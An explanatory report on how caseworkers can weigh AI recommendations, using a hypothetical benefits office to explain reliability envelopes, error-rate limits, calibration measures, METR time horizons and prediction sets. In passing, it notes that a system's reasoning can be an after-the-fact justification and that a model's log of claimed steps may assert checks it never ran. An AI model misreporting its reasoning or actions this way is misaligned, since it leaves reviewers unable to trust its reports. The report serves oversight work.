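# Assessing AI recommendations: reliability envelopes, stated confidence and anomalies in reasoning

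## What a reviewer sees and what a reliability envelope is

Many organisations use AI systems to recommend decisions that a person, the reviewer, then accepts, rejects or checks further. In lending, hiring and healthcare, researchers and policymakers have often wanted a reviewer to catch the system's failures. As Schoeffer, Jakubik and Vössing (2024) point out, this assumes that people can correct the failures when they occur. The reviewer often cannot redo the whole case. Apart from the case file, the reviewer usually has the system's record on earlier cases, its stated confidence for the current one, and the reasoning it shows.

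A hypothetical benefits office pays a housing supplement. An AI system reads each claim and recommends granting or refusing it, and a caseworker decides. Before using the system, the office tested it on 1,000 past claims for which senior staff had established the correct outcome. It made the wrong recommendation on 50 of them, an observed error rate of 5 percent. The errors included both wrong grants and wrong refusals.

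A reviewer opens the claim of a woman who worked abroad for part of last year. The screen shows the recommendation "refuse" and a stated confidence of 90 percent. Below that is a five-step text that lists her wages, adds a foreign pension, compares the total with the income limit of 320 euros a week and concludes that she is over it. Her weekly income is given as 310 euros in the second step and 340 in the fourth. A careful office also displays the result of the test on 1,000 claims at the foot of the screen.

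*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of work as signal detection, in which the overseer collects cues until they justify stepping in. In this account, the cues have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. Each of these conditions can fail in the benefits office. The test record may sit in a file that caseworkers never open. A tired reviewer may miss the 30-euro discrepancy. A reviewer who does notice it still has to judge whether it means that the refusal is wrong or only that the text is untidy.

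### The demonstrated reliability envelope

A demonstrated reliability envelope is the set of conditions under which tests of a given system version have shown an error rate below a stated limit, at a stated statistical confidence. The phrase has no standard definition, so this report uses this one throughout and shortens the phrase to "envelope".

Engineers use "envelope" in related senses. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) require a claim of reliability to have a definition of failure, an operational envelope and documented evidence. Their envelope specifies the intended users, inputs, tools and expected changes, and the evidence is a separate item. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* describes testing a system at and beyond the edges of its intended domain to find where it stops being safe. In the definition of a reliability envelope,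 the word "demonstrated" makes evidence a requirement, so a kind of claim that nobody tested lies outside the envelope, even if the designers planned for it from the start.

For the benefits office, an envelope might be that version 4.2 of the system, using the current rulebook, gives the wrong recommendation on fewer than 7 percent of new housing claims of the kinds tested, at 95 percent statistical confidence.

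The version comes first because the evidence applies to only one configuration. Pan and colleagues propose that an organisation document every change to a model, prompt, policy, tool or workflow and retest whatever the change affects. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no single component appears to have failed. The benefits office could have the same problem if it replaced the rulebook the system uses. Even with the same model, the 1,000 old results would no longer be enough to establish how the system performs.

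The task matters for a similar reason. The office tested the system's recommendations to grant or refuse, but not whether it calculates payment amounts correctly or handles appeals well. A good record on the first task is at most weak evidence about the others.

The kind of case is harder to specify. A slice is a subset of cases that share a feature, such as claims with overseas records. The 50 errors may be unevenly spread across slices. If they cluster among claims with overseas records, the error rate for a reviewer checking one of those claims is much higher than the 5 percent average. The description of the cases also has to match the cases that arrive. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for healthcare, recommends that designers start from how people actually work, not how the work should be done in principle. In a benefits office, the description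 would have to cover blurred scans, missing pages and payslips in three languages.

The error limit is a choice, and it depends on what counts as an error, which here means a wrong recommendation. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer that follows an invalid argument as a failure of reasoning. That is defensible where the reasoning itself authorises an action, but it would make it impossible to test whether faulty reasoning predicts a wrong answer, because every faulty chain would already count as an error. Pan and colleagues also weight the probability of a violation by its severity. The office has reason to do something similar, perhaps by setting separate limits for wrong refusals, which may leave a tenant unable to pay the rent, and wrong grants, which cost public money.

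Statistical confidence accounts for the possibility that a test result was due to luck. If the true error rate were 7 percent or more, a random sample of 1,000 claims would produce 50 or fewer errors less than one time in twenty, so the record supports an upper limit of 7 percent at 95 percent statistical confidence. It does not support a limit of 5 percent, because the true rate could easily be slightly higher than the observed rate. The 95 percent describes the test and is unrelated to the 90 percent on the reviewer's screen, which the system attached to one claim.

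A system's reliability outside its envelope has not been established. The system may do well on claims with overseas records, but the office has not shown that it does. A generally capable system does not necessarily have a wide envelope. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) observes that a highly capable system can be unreliable and that a less capable one can be highly reliable within its envelope.

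### Comparison with automated vehicles and chemical prediction

Two fields have used bounded claims of this sort for years. One is automated driving, where the bounded region is called the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it, following the engineering standard SAE J3016, as the operating conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These conditions typically restrict place, weather and time of day.

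Under the original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the manufacturer sets the vehicle's operating boundaries. The vehicle must recognise these boundaries from conditions such as rain, fog, light and lane markings, and bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches one. The University of York guidance for vehicles suggests that a developer who cannot show that the vehicle is safe within the defined conditions may need to restrict them further.

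The idea is easy to apply in other fields where instruments can measure the conditions. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, describes a Confiance.AI case in which a model checks photographs of welds for defects. Experts set limits on the brightness of the image, its rotation (up to 30 degrees either way) and the shift in the piece's position (up to 5 millimetres). According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), nobody has generalised operational design domains beyond their automotive attributes to AI systems at large, though the weld case is at least an isolated exception. Limits are much harder to set for benefit claims, because no sensor detects that a family's circumstances are unusual.

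The closer parallel is in chemistry, where regulators use models that predict a property of a substance, such as its toxicity, from its structure. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023, since followed by a second edition) defines such a model's applicability domain as the range of structures and responses over which it predicts "with a given reliability". Unlike an operational design domain, which describes what the designer intended, this definition is based on performance. The framework also notes that developers can generally get better performance by drawing the domain more narrowly. Similarly, the benefits office could exclude every claim with foreign income and might then be able to advertise a lower error rate, but caseworkers would have to handle more claims without the AI's help.

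The OECD framework is also useful for single cases, because even a valid model can produce an unacceptable prediction. An assessor first asks whether the substance falls within the model's domain. If it clearly falls outside, the assessor should normally not consider the prediction further. If it lies near the boundary, or its position is unclear, the assessor has to examine the reliability of that prediction. Being within the numerical ranges is not always enough. If the developers built a model for certain classes of organic chemical, the assessor should set aside its prediction for another class even when the physical measurements fit. Similarly, a benefit claim can have an ordinary income and rent but involve a legal status that was not in the test.

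Chemists have not settled how to draw the line. Hanser, Barber and colleagues (2016), in *Applicability domain*, complain that the variety of methods confuses users and makes models almost impossible to compare. They propose assessing confidence separately for the model, the prediction and the decision. A similar division suits the benefits office. The reviewer can use the envelope to see which claims the system has earned some trust on. For a single claim inside it, the reviewer has to turn to the stated confidence and the reasoning.

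### Terms for confidence, reasoning and reliance

Stated confidence is the probability a system gives that its answer is right, as a number or in words such as "very likely". Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If the benefits system is well calibrated, nine in ten of the recommendations it makes with 90 percent confidence should be correct. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so a single refusal at 90 percent confidence cannot confirm or refute it. Rabanser and colleagues note that poor calibration leads users to trust a system too much or to defer needlessly.

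Discrimination is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. Good calibration does not guarantee it. Suppose the system stated 95 percent confidence on all 1,000 test claims. Because 950 of its recommendations were right, the score would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help the reviewer find the 50 wrong ones.

An anomaly is a feature of a reasoning chain that a reviewer or an automatic checker treats as a sign of error. The two figures for weekly income are one example. An unsupported premise would be another, such as assuming that the foreign pension arrives every week when no document in the file gives its frequency. Pan and colleagues add unjustified leaps, omitted constraints and contradictions between repeated runs. A reviewer cannot find contradictions between runs by reading a single text. Two rates describe how well a check for anomalies works: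 the hit rate is the share of wrong answers it flags (here, out of 50), and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers it flags (here, out of 950).

Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning chain matches the process that produced the answer. If an earlier caseworker's note in the file, "probably ineligible", tipped the system towards refusal but the text on the screen covers only income, the chain is unfaithful even if its arithmetic is correct. A chain can also be faithful and wrong if it accurately shows a calculation that contains a mistake.

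Over-reliance means accepting wrong recommendations, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. In the test claims, a caseworker over-relies by approving any of the 50 errors and under-relies by overturning any of the other 950 recommendations. Schoeffer and colleagues insist on separating reliance from the quality of the resulting decisions. Two reviewers can rely on the system equally often and still differ in how many decisions they get right. Suppose each rejects 50 of the 1,000 recommendations and reverses the outcome. If the first finds exactly the 50 errors, all 1,000 decisions are right. If the second picks 50 at random, about 905 are right, which is worse than the 950 that come from accepting everything.

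### Four texts that may all be called reasoning

The reasoning chain is the step-by-step text shown with an answer. Researchers also call it a chain of thought or a trace. A reviewer may see any of four kinds of text under the heading "Reasoning".

The reasoning a reviewer sees may be the raw chain, which the model generates before its answer and which can therefore have influenced the result. Raw chains can be long and messy. The benefits system might begin with 310 euros, then correct the figure to 340 because it had left out part of the pension. The two figures would look like a contradiction on the screen, although the second corrects the first.

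The reasoning a reviewer sees may be a summary of the model's raw chain of reasoning, supplied by the company that provides the model. Summarizing can remove a contradiction from the original or introduce a new one. A summary without anomalies is therefore weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a raw chain without them, and an anomaly in a summary may not have been in the raw chain.

The text may also be an explanation written after the answer, as when the caseworker asks the system why it refused. Such an explanation cannot have contributed to the refusal, but it may still contain a good argument that the caseworker can check against the file. Even when reasoning appears before the answer, it may not have contributed to it. Pan and colleagues warn that a fluent chain of thought can be post hoc, a justification for a conclusion the model had reached by other means.

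The fourth text is a log of claimed steps, such as "checked the tax register" or "confirmed the pension with the foreign authority". The reviewer can test these claims if the surrounding software keeps its own record of the system's actions. Pan and colleagues recommend a trajectory log that links each task to the system configuration, the information retrieved, the tools used and the permissions checked. If a complete record contains no query to the tax register, the system did not check it, even if that step appears in the text on the screen.

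Four kinds of evidence bear on how far a reviewer can use test records, stated confidence and anomalies in reasoning. Statistical theory shows what each could justify under certain assumptions. Tests of models measure whether stated confidence and visible reasoning track correct answers. Experiments with people measure how reviewers use this information, and evidence from deployed systems shows how well the review process works with real cases and limited time.

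## How a test record shows where a system is reliable

### What a record without errors can show

A system that passes every test may still make errors, because a short run of successes can be luck. Suppose that a system has a true error rate p on some kind of case, and that an organisation tests it on n cases of that kind. If the cases are independent, so that an error on one makes an error on another no more likely, the system gets each case right with probability 1 − p and all n right with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

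(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this rule whenever they read of an operation with a complication rate of zero.

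After 300 cases without an error, the exact upper limit on the error rate is 0.99 percent, and after 30 it is 9.5 percent. A caseworker who has watched the benefits system handle 30 student claims without a mistake therefore has good evidence only that it gets fewer than about one in ten wrong. To bring the limit down to 1 percent, she would need to see about 270 more, all correct.

Published limits for the same record can differ because statisticians divide the 5 percent differently. A teaching note from the University of York sets the limit at the error rate that gives a clean run a probability of 2.5 percent, which raises the limits to 1.2 percent for 300 cases and 11.6 percent for 30. This is the usual method for a two-sided interval, which assigns 2.5 percent to each end. With no errors, the lower end is zero and the true rate cannot be below it, so the nominal 95 percent interval provides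 97.5 percent confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. An office that only wants to know how bad the system might be can use the one-sided limit if it states that the limit is one-sided.

The upper limit is also a poor substitute for a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it as one to be conservative may backfire in later decisions. If the benefits office ranked slices by their upper limits to decide which claims staff should double-check, 30 student claims with no errors would look worse than a large slice with an observed error rate of 5 percent. The paper recommends combining the test results with what people already know. If the office judged its experience with similar claims to be worth 100 tests with 5 errors, adding the 30 error-free student claims would give an estimate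 of 5 in 130, or 3.8 percent. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to defend the choice of 100 and 5.

It is easy to overlook whether test cases are independent. Suppose that all 30 student claims came with payslips from the same university. The system would probably get most of the claims right if it read the layout of those payslips correctly, and most of them wrong if it didn't. The 30 claims would be closer to one test than to 30. Running the system 30 times on the same claim has the same problem.

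### How an average hides a weak slice

The office's full record has 50 errors in 1,000 claims, but this total doesn't show which kinds of claims have more errors. Suppose that staff sort the claims and find 18 errors among the 900 routine claims and 32 among the 100 with overseas records. An exact binomial interval gives the range of plausible underlying error rates for each group. For the routine claims, the upper end is the error rate at which the probability of 18 or fewer errors would be 2.5 percent, and the lower end is the rate at which the probability of 18 or more would be 2.5 percent.

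| Claims | Tested | Errors | Observed error rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 18 | 2% | 1.2% to 3.1% |
| Overseas records | 100 | 32 | 32% | 23% to 42% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 3.7% to 6.5% |

The system is right on 95 percent of claims overall, but a tenth of the claims account for almost two thirds of its errors. For routine claims, the one-sided upper limit on the error rate is just under 3 percent, so the office could state a tighter reliability envelope for them than the 7 percent it started with. For overseas claims, including that of the woman with the foreign pension, even the lower end of the interval for the error rate is more than three times that 7 percent.

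The average also depends on the mix of claims. If claims with overseas records rose from 10 to 30 percent of the total, the overall error rate would rise from 5 to 11 percent (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 32), even if the system stayed the same. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) raises the same problem for people working with an AI system, since the team can improve on average while doing worse for some subgroups.

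Such differences can be large, as OpenAI's figures on its own research agents show. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing software to run and serve models. A manager who knew only the 46 percent figure would check the monitoring too much and the software too little.

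If the office keeps splitting until every kind of claim has its own slice, the slices may become too small to show a low error rate. If it divides the 1,000 claims into 20 slices of 50, even a slice with no errors can't support an upper limit below 5.8 percent on the error rate. To support a limit of 7 percent, a slice needs 42 claims with no errors, or 66 with one.

Splitting also produces false discoveries. Suppose the true error rate is 5 percent in all 20 slices. Each slice of 50 has about a 4 percent chance of showing six or more errors, an observed rate of at least 12 percent. Across 20 slices, the chance that at least one has six or more errors is about 54 percent, and the chance that at least one has no errors is about 80 percent. An office that looked for patterns would probably find both a "problem" group and a "safe" group, even though the differences were due to chance.

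A simple correction is to divide the 5 percent allowance for error by the number of slices. With 20 slices, each gets 0.25 percent, and the limit for a slice of 50 claims with no errors rises from 5.8 to 11.3 percent. If the office can check enough claims, a better remedy is to use one batch to look for suspicious slices and a fresh batch to test them. Either step is hardly necessary for the overseas slice, because if its true error rate were 5 percent, the chance of 32 or more errors in 100 would be far below one in a billion. Most real differences are less obvious, so it makes sense to choose the first few slices for reasons staff can state in advance, such as a known difficulty with foreign documents.

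### Judging whether a new case is inside the envelope

Suppose the office now limits the system's reliability envelope to routine claims, where the error rate is below 3 percent. A caseworker still has to decide whether each claim is routine.

The most direct way to describe where a system is reliable is to list the conditions: a new housing claim, all income from domestic sources, every page legible, the current rulebook. Anyone can apply or dispute such a list. It fails when the person who wrote it missed a condition, or when a relevant fact is hard to see, such as a foreign employer who appears only on page nine. A claim can also meet every condition separately and still be unlike anything in the test, because five features with four possible values each make 1,024 combinations, more than the number of claims the office tested. The Alan Turing Institute lists this kind of incomplete coverage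 among the limitations of testing at the boundaries of a system's domain, and adds that the results may not carry over to novel situations beyond the boundaries tested.

The caseworker can also compare the new claim with the tested ones. Software can represent each claim as a list of numbers, calculate the distance from the new claim to each test claim, and show her the 20 nearest with their results. If the system got nine of the 20 wrong, she has good reason to look closely. If it got all 20 right, the upper limit on its error rate is still 14 percent, and that assumes she can treat the 20 as a random sample of claims like this one. A more serious problem is that the distance may not reflect what decides a claim. Two claims may match in rent, income and household size but differ in one word about residence status that reverses the outcome. The software would calculate a small distance between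 them unless someone had set it to give that word enough weight.

An out-of-distribution score automates the comparison by measuring how unusual an input is relative to a reference set, for example by using distances within the model's numerical representation of the input. The office could flag any claim that scores higher than 95 percent of the tested claims did. This would also flag about one in twenty ordinary claims, and it could miss a new kind of claim if the representation doesn't capture what makes it new.

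A deeper problem with using such scores to define an envelope is that the system can be unreliable on familiar cases and reliable on unfamiliar ones. Overseas claims made up a tenth of the office's test, so a detector built from the test claims would rate many of them as ordinary, but the system gets about a third of overseas claims wrong. The detector might also rate a claim on an old paper form as very unusual even though the claim is easy to decide. Prediction sets, which give a list of possible answers instead of one, rely on the same assumption that new cases resemble earlier ones.

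A caseworker can therefore place a claim outside the envelope if it fails any of these checks, but a claim that passes them all may still not belong inside. She has most reason to trust the result when people who know the work wrote the conditions and the system also has a good record on the nearest tested claims.

### What voids a record

Even a carefully measured reliability envelope can become outdated without anyone noticing. A change in the mix of claims is the easiest to correct for, because the office can recalculate the average error rate if the rate within each slice stays the same. Recalculating doesn't work when the claims themselves change. For example, if a new treaty alters how foreign authorities report pensions, the old overseas results come from tests on documents the office no longer receives. A system can also become less reliable when it is used in a new place, as a sepsis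 model did in new hospitals.

When the office retests a new version of the model, it needs to compare error rates for each type of claim as well as the totals. Suppose the new version also makes 50 errors on the 1,000 claims, but 38 are on routine claims and 12 on overseas ones. The overall accuracy is still 95 percent, and the new version is much better on overseas claims. But the observed error rate for routine claims has more than doubled, to 4.2 percent, so the envelope of 3 percent no longer holds.

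Test items can leak, meaning that they or close copies of them were in the model's training data. The model may then have memorized the answers. If 200 of the office's 1,000 claims had leaked and the system got all of those right, all 50 errors would be among the other 800. The observed error rate would be 6.25 percent and the one-sided upper limit 7.8 percent, above the 7 percent originally stated. A milder form of the same problem occurs when an office keeps adjusting the system's instructions until the results on the test claims improve. The only safe remedy is to test the system on a fresh set of claims.

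The answers used for marking may be wrong. If senior staff misjudged 20 of the 1,000 claims, the true number of errors could be between 30 and 70, because each misjudged claim either makes a correct recommendation look like an error or hides a real error. Hidden errors are more likely if the system learned from the same staff's past decisions, since it may have copied their mistakes.

Records from live use may miss errors that a planned test would catch, because nobody may ever discover them. A tenant who is wrongly refused the supplement may appeal, but one who wrongly receives it has little reason to complain. If staff discover only a fraction d of all errors, a clean record of n claims supports a limit on the error rate of about 3/(n × d) instead of 3/n. For 300 claims, the limit rises from 1 percent to 2 percent if staff discover half of the errors, and to almost 10 percent if they discover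 one in ten. An office that does not know its discovery rate cannot calculate a limit, and should take a random sample of accepted recommendations and work out those claims from scratch.

### METR's time horizons as an envelope drawn by task length

The best-known attempt to identify where AI systems succeed is based on task length. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

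METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an AI agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, and that staff check the results for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 100 percent, to the agent's success against the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is

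P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives exactly one half. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter time at which the same curve gives 0.8.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. (AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the measure's creators, rounds the first figure to 4 hours 50 minutes.) Requiring success four times in five instead of half the time therefore shortens the horizon by a factor of almost 11.

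An error rate of one in five is still far too high for most decisions. The two published horizons are enough to calculate what the curve would imply at higher success rates. With h = 289 minutes and P = 0.8 at 27 minutes, b is about 0.585. This gives a task length of just under 2 minutes at 95 percent and about 7 seconds at 99 percent.

These last two figures are extrapolated from METR's two horizons, well beyond what the data support, and METR publishes no such estimate. They are also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If the 80 percent horizon were 35 minutes instead of 27, the figure for 99 percent would more than double, to about 16 seconds. The shape of the curve is also in doubt. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm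 of the time a human needs. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. If so, a curve that assumes a steady slope will be least trustworthy for the short tasks on which a 99 percent horizon depends.

METR says it does not report a 99 percent horizon because that would require many more tasks, these would have to be very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. By the rule of three, supporting a success rate of 99 percent takes about 300 independent tasks with no failures, all of roughly the same length, while Fithian's 228 tasks range from seconds to many hours. METR nevertheless expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50 percent is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95 or 99 percent. The two positions are compatible, since a horizon of a few seconds could double as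 fast as one of several hours and still be a few minutes long after several doublings. The present length matters more to a reviewer than the trend, and Marcus is right that it has not been measured at such high reliability.

The newest models are hard to measure at the top of the scale. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that by April 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few that could show where it would fail. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anyone using these results as a reliability envelope should take the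 lower end of the interval, which for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours, and even that estimate is only for succeeding half the time.

The choice of tasks also moves the boundary. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 unchanged models on a revised set of tasks in January, the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, and Opus 4.5's rose by 11 percent. The horizons of two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. According to a forum post on the update, *METR Time Horizons*, METR had added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. In March it also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates.

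METR published a further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and "can finish" presumably refers to the 50 percent horizon. The update also included tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review. Task length alone would not have shown this, because a two-hour task may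 be well inside the boundary if a computer can check the answer and far outside it if the work is to choose a good research question.

Outside analysts disagree about how much such problems weaken the measure. A blogger writing as ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-minute horizon for Opus 4.5 could be anywhere from about 12 minutes to about an hour. The measure is therefore better evidence of how fast models improve than of which tasks to trust them with.

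Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes much further and argues that the benchmark reveals almost nothing of substance, partly because its tasks are so unlike real ones. He draws on METR's own list of differences: a computer scores every task, no other agents take part, resources are seldom tight and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. METR accepts that its tasks are "cleaner" than paid work and that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. Company data also suggest that models do worse on real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that models reach 80 percent success on internal tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour for ambiguous or impossible requests. On METR's tasks, the 80 percent horizon of Mythos Preview is 4 hours. The models and the ways of timing tasks differ,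 so the comparison is loose, but those differences alone probably don't explain such a wide gap. Witkin's conclusion is still too strong. Like most reliability envelopes, the horizons are informative about a limited set of tasks, in this case self-contained software tasks that a computer can mark, and are of little use for judging performance on others.

Even with better test tasks, a reviewer could not tell from the length of a new two-hour task whether the model can do it. METR originally estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that the model succeeded in every attempt on about a third, failed in every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate is therefore mostly an average of tasks the model can do and tasks it cannot.

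### Belief without insight into the mechanism

Nobody at the benefits office can explain how the model turns a claim into a recommendation. One argument from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, is that a good record is enough to justify believing the recommendation anyway. It starts from Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. On this view, a person may be justified in trusting her memory without knowing any neuroscience.

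Computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018, extends this to computer simulations, algorithms and AI systems. In Ferrario and colleagues' version, a person is justified in accepting a system's output for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task, meaning that it usually produces adequate results in the kinds of case it is used for. The test record is part of the evidence for reliability. Ferrario and colleagues also count how well the system's design fits the knowledge of the field, and whether institutions monitor it, audit it and let people contest its results. For the benefits office, this further evidence would include checks that the system applies the legal definition of income and that caseworkers hear about every update.

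On this view, a caseworker may accept a routine recommendation without understanding the model. New evidence can remove that justification, as the 32 errors among the overseas claims do for the woman's refusal. This position seems sensible and matches how people use thermometers and laboratory tests. The words "for that task" matter because the same system is reliable for one slice of cases and unreliable for another.

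The main objection is that a test record can't settle whether a particular recommendation is right. Ferrario and colleagues attribute reliability to the process, not to any one use of it, and accept that a reliable process will sometimes be wrong. Of the 900 routine recommendations in the test, 18 were wrong, and a caseworker would have had the same justification for accepting those as for accepting the other 882. It is also unclear which record applies. The woman's claim belongs to the group of all claims, with an error rate of 5 percent, to the group with overseas records, at 32 percent, and perhaps to a group with one foreign pension and complete papers. The last group fits her claim best, but the office has tested only six such claims, which is almost no evidence. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right group the generality problem for reliabilism.

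A caseworker has to act on some error rate, and the rate for the narrowest slice with a decent number of tests is arguably a reasonable choice. For the woman, that rate is 32 percent. Even if it is correct, the caseworker would make 32 errors by accepting all 100 overseas recommendations and 68 by reversing them all. To make fewer than 32, the caseworker needs something that differs between the right and wrong recommendations within the slice.

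## How to calculate what confidence and anomaly flags tell a reviewer

The system's stated confidence and any anomalies in its reasoning chains might also help the caseworker tell the 32 wrong overseas recommendations from the 68 right ones. If the office measures how often each coincides with a wrong answer, it can calculate how much each should change a caseworker's estimate.

### Measures of stated confidence

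Write p for the confidence a system states in an answer, and let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The system is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of p,

P(c = 1 | stated confidence = p) = p

where the bar means "given". No test has enough cases to check every value of p separately, so researchers group answers with similar confidence into bins. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each:

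ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here bin m holds n_m of the n answers. Suppose the benefits system states 99 percent confidence on 800 of the test claims and gets 776 right (97 percent), and states 80 percent on the other 200 and gets 174 right (87 percent). The gaps are 2 and 7 points, so the ECE is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3 points. The system is overconfident in the 99 percent bin and underconfident in the 80 percent bin, and both gaps add to the total.

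The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (p_i − c_i)²

A lower score is better. A right answer at 99 percent confidence adds almost nothing to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.98. A system gets its best expected score by stating the true probability rather than a higher or lower one.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

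*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) reports all three measures together, because a model that states its average accuracy on every question can look well calibrated even though its stated confidence doesn't help identify which answers are likely to be wrong. The benefits system that states 95 percent on every claim has an ECE of zero, but its right and wrong answers all have the same stated confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. It is right on 68 percent of overseas claims, where it is overconfident by 27 points, and on 98 percent of routine claims, where it is underconfident by 3 points. There are nine times as many routine claims, so the two errors cancel in the total.

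| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every claim | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.50 |
| 99% on 800 claims, 80% on 200 | 3 points | 0.0472 | 0.67 |
| 98% on routine claims, 68% on overseas | 0 | 0.0394 | 0.78 |

The system in the middle row has the worst calibration error (ECE) of the three, but it is more useful to a caseworker than a constant 95 percent because she can at least check the 200 lower-confidence claims more carefully. An office that chose a system by ECE alone would rank the less useful one higher.

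The system in the bottom row scores best on every measure, but all its discrimination comes from distinguishing overseas claims from routine ones, which the caseworker can do herself. Every overseas claim gets the same stated confidence, 68 percent, so the AUROC within that slice is 0.5 again. The office therefore has to calculate these measures within each slice as well as overall. The usual shortage of cases makes the slice estimates imprecise. With only 100 overseas claims, the 27-point overconfidence could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 37 points.

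### Prediction sets and what they guarantee

Conformal prediction is a way to build prediction sets (lists of possible answers) that include the right answer at a chosen rate. It works with any model that produces scores, even bad ones. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version. If the benefits office wanted its sets to include the correct outcome 98 percent of the time, it would proceed as follows:

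1. The system gives "grant" and "refuse" a probability each on 1,000 claims with known outcomes, none of which its developers used in training.
2. The office scores each claim as 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the correct outcome. A high score means that the system was badly wrong.
3. The office sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the miss rate it will tolerate. Here 1,001 × 0.98 is 980.98, so it takes the 981st. Suppose this score is 0.85.
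4. For a new claim, the set includes every outcome that would score 0.85 or less, which means every outcome with a probability of at least 15 percent.

For the claim from the woman with the foreign pension, the system gives "refuse" 90 percent and "grant" 10 percent, so the set contains only "refuse". For a claim with an 80 to 20 split, the set would contain both outcomes, and a caseworker would have to decide the claim without the system's help.

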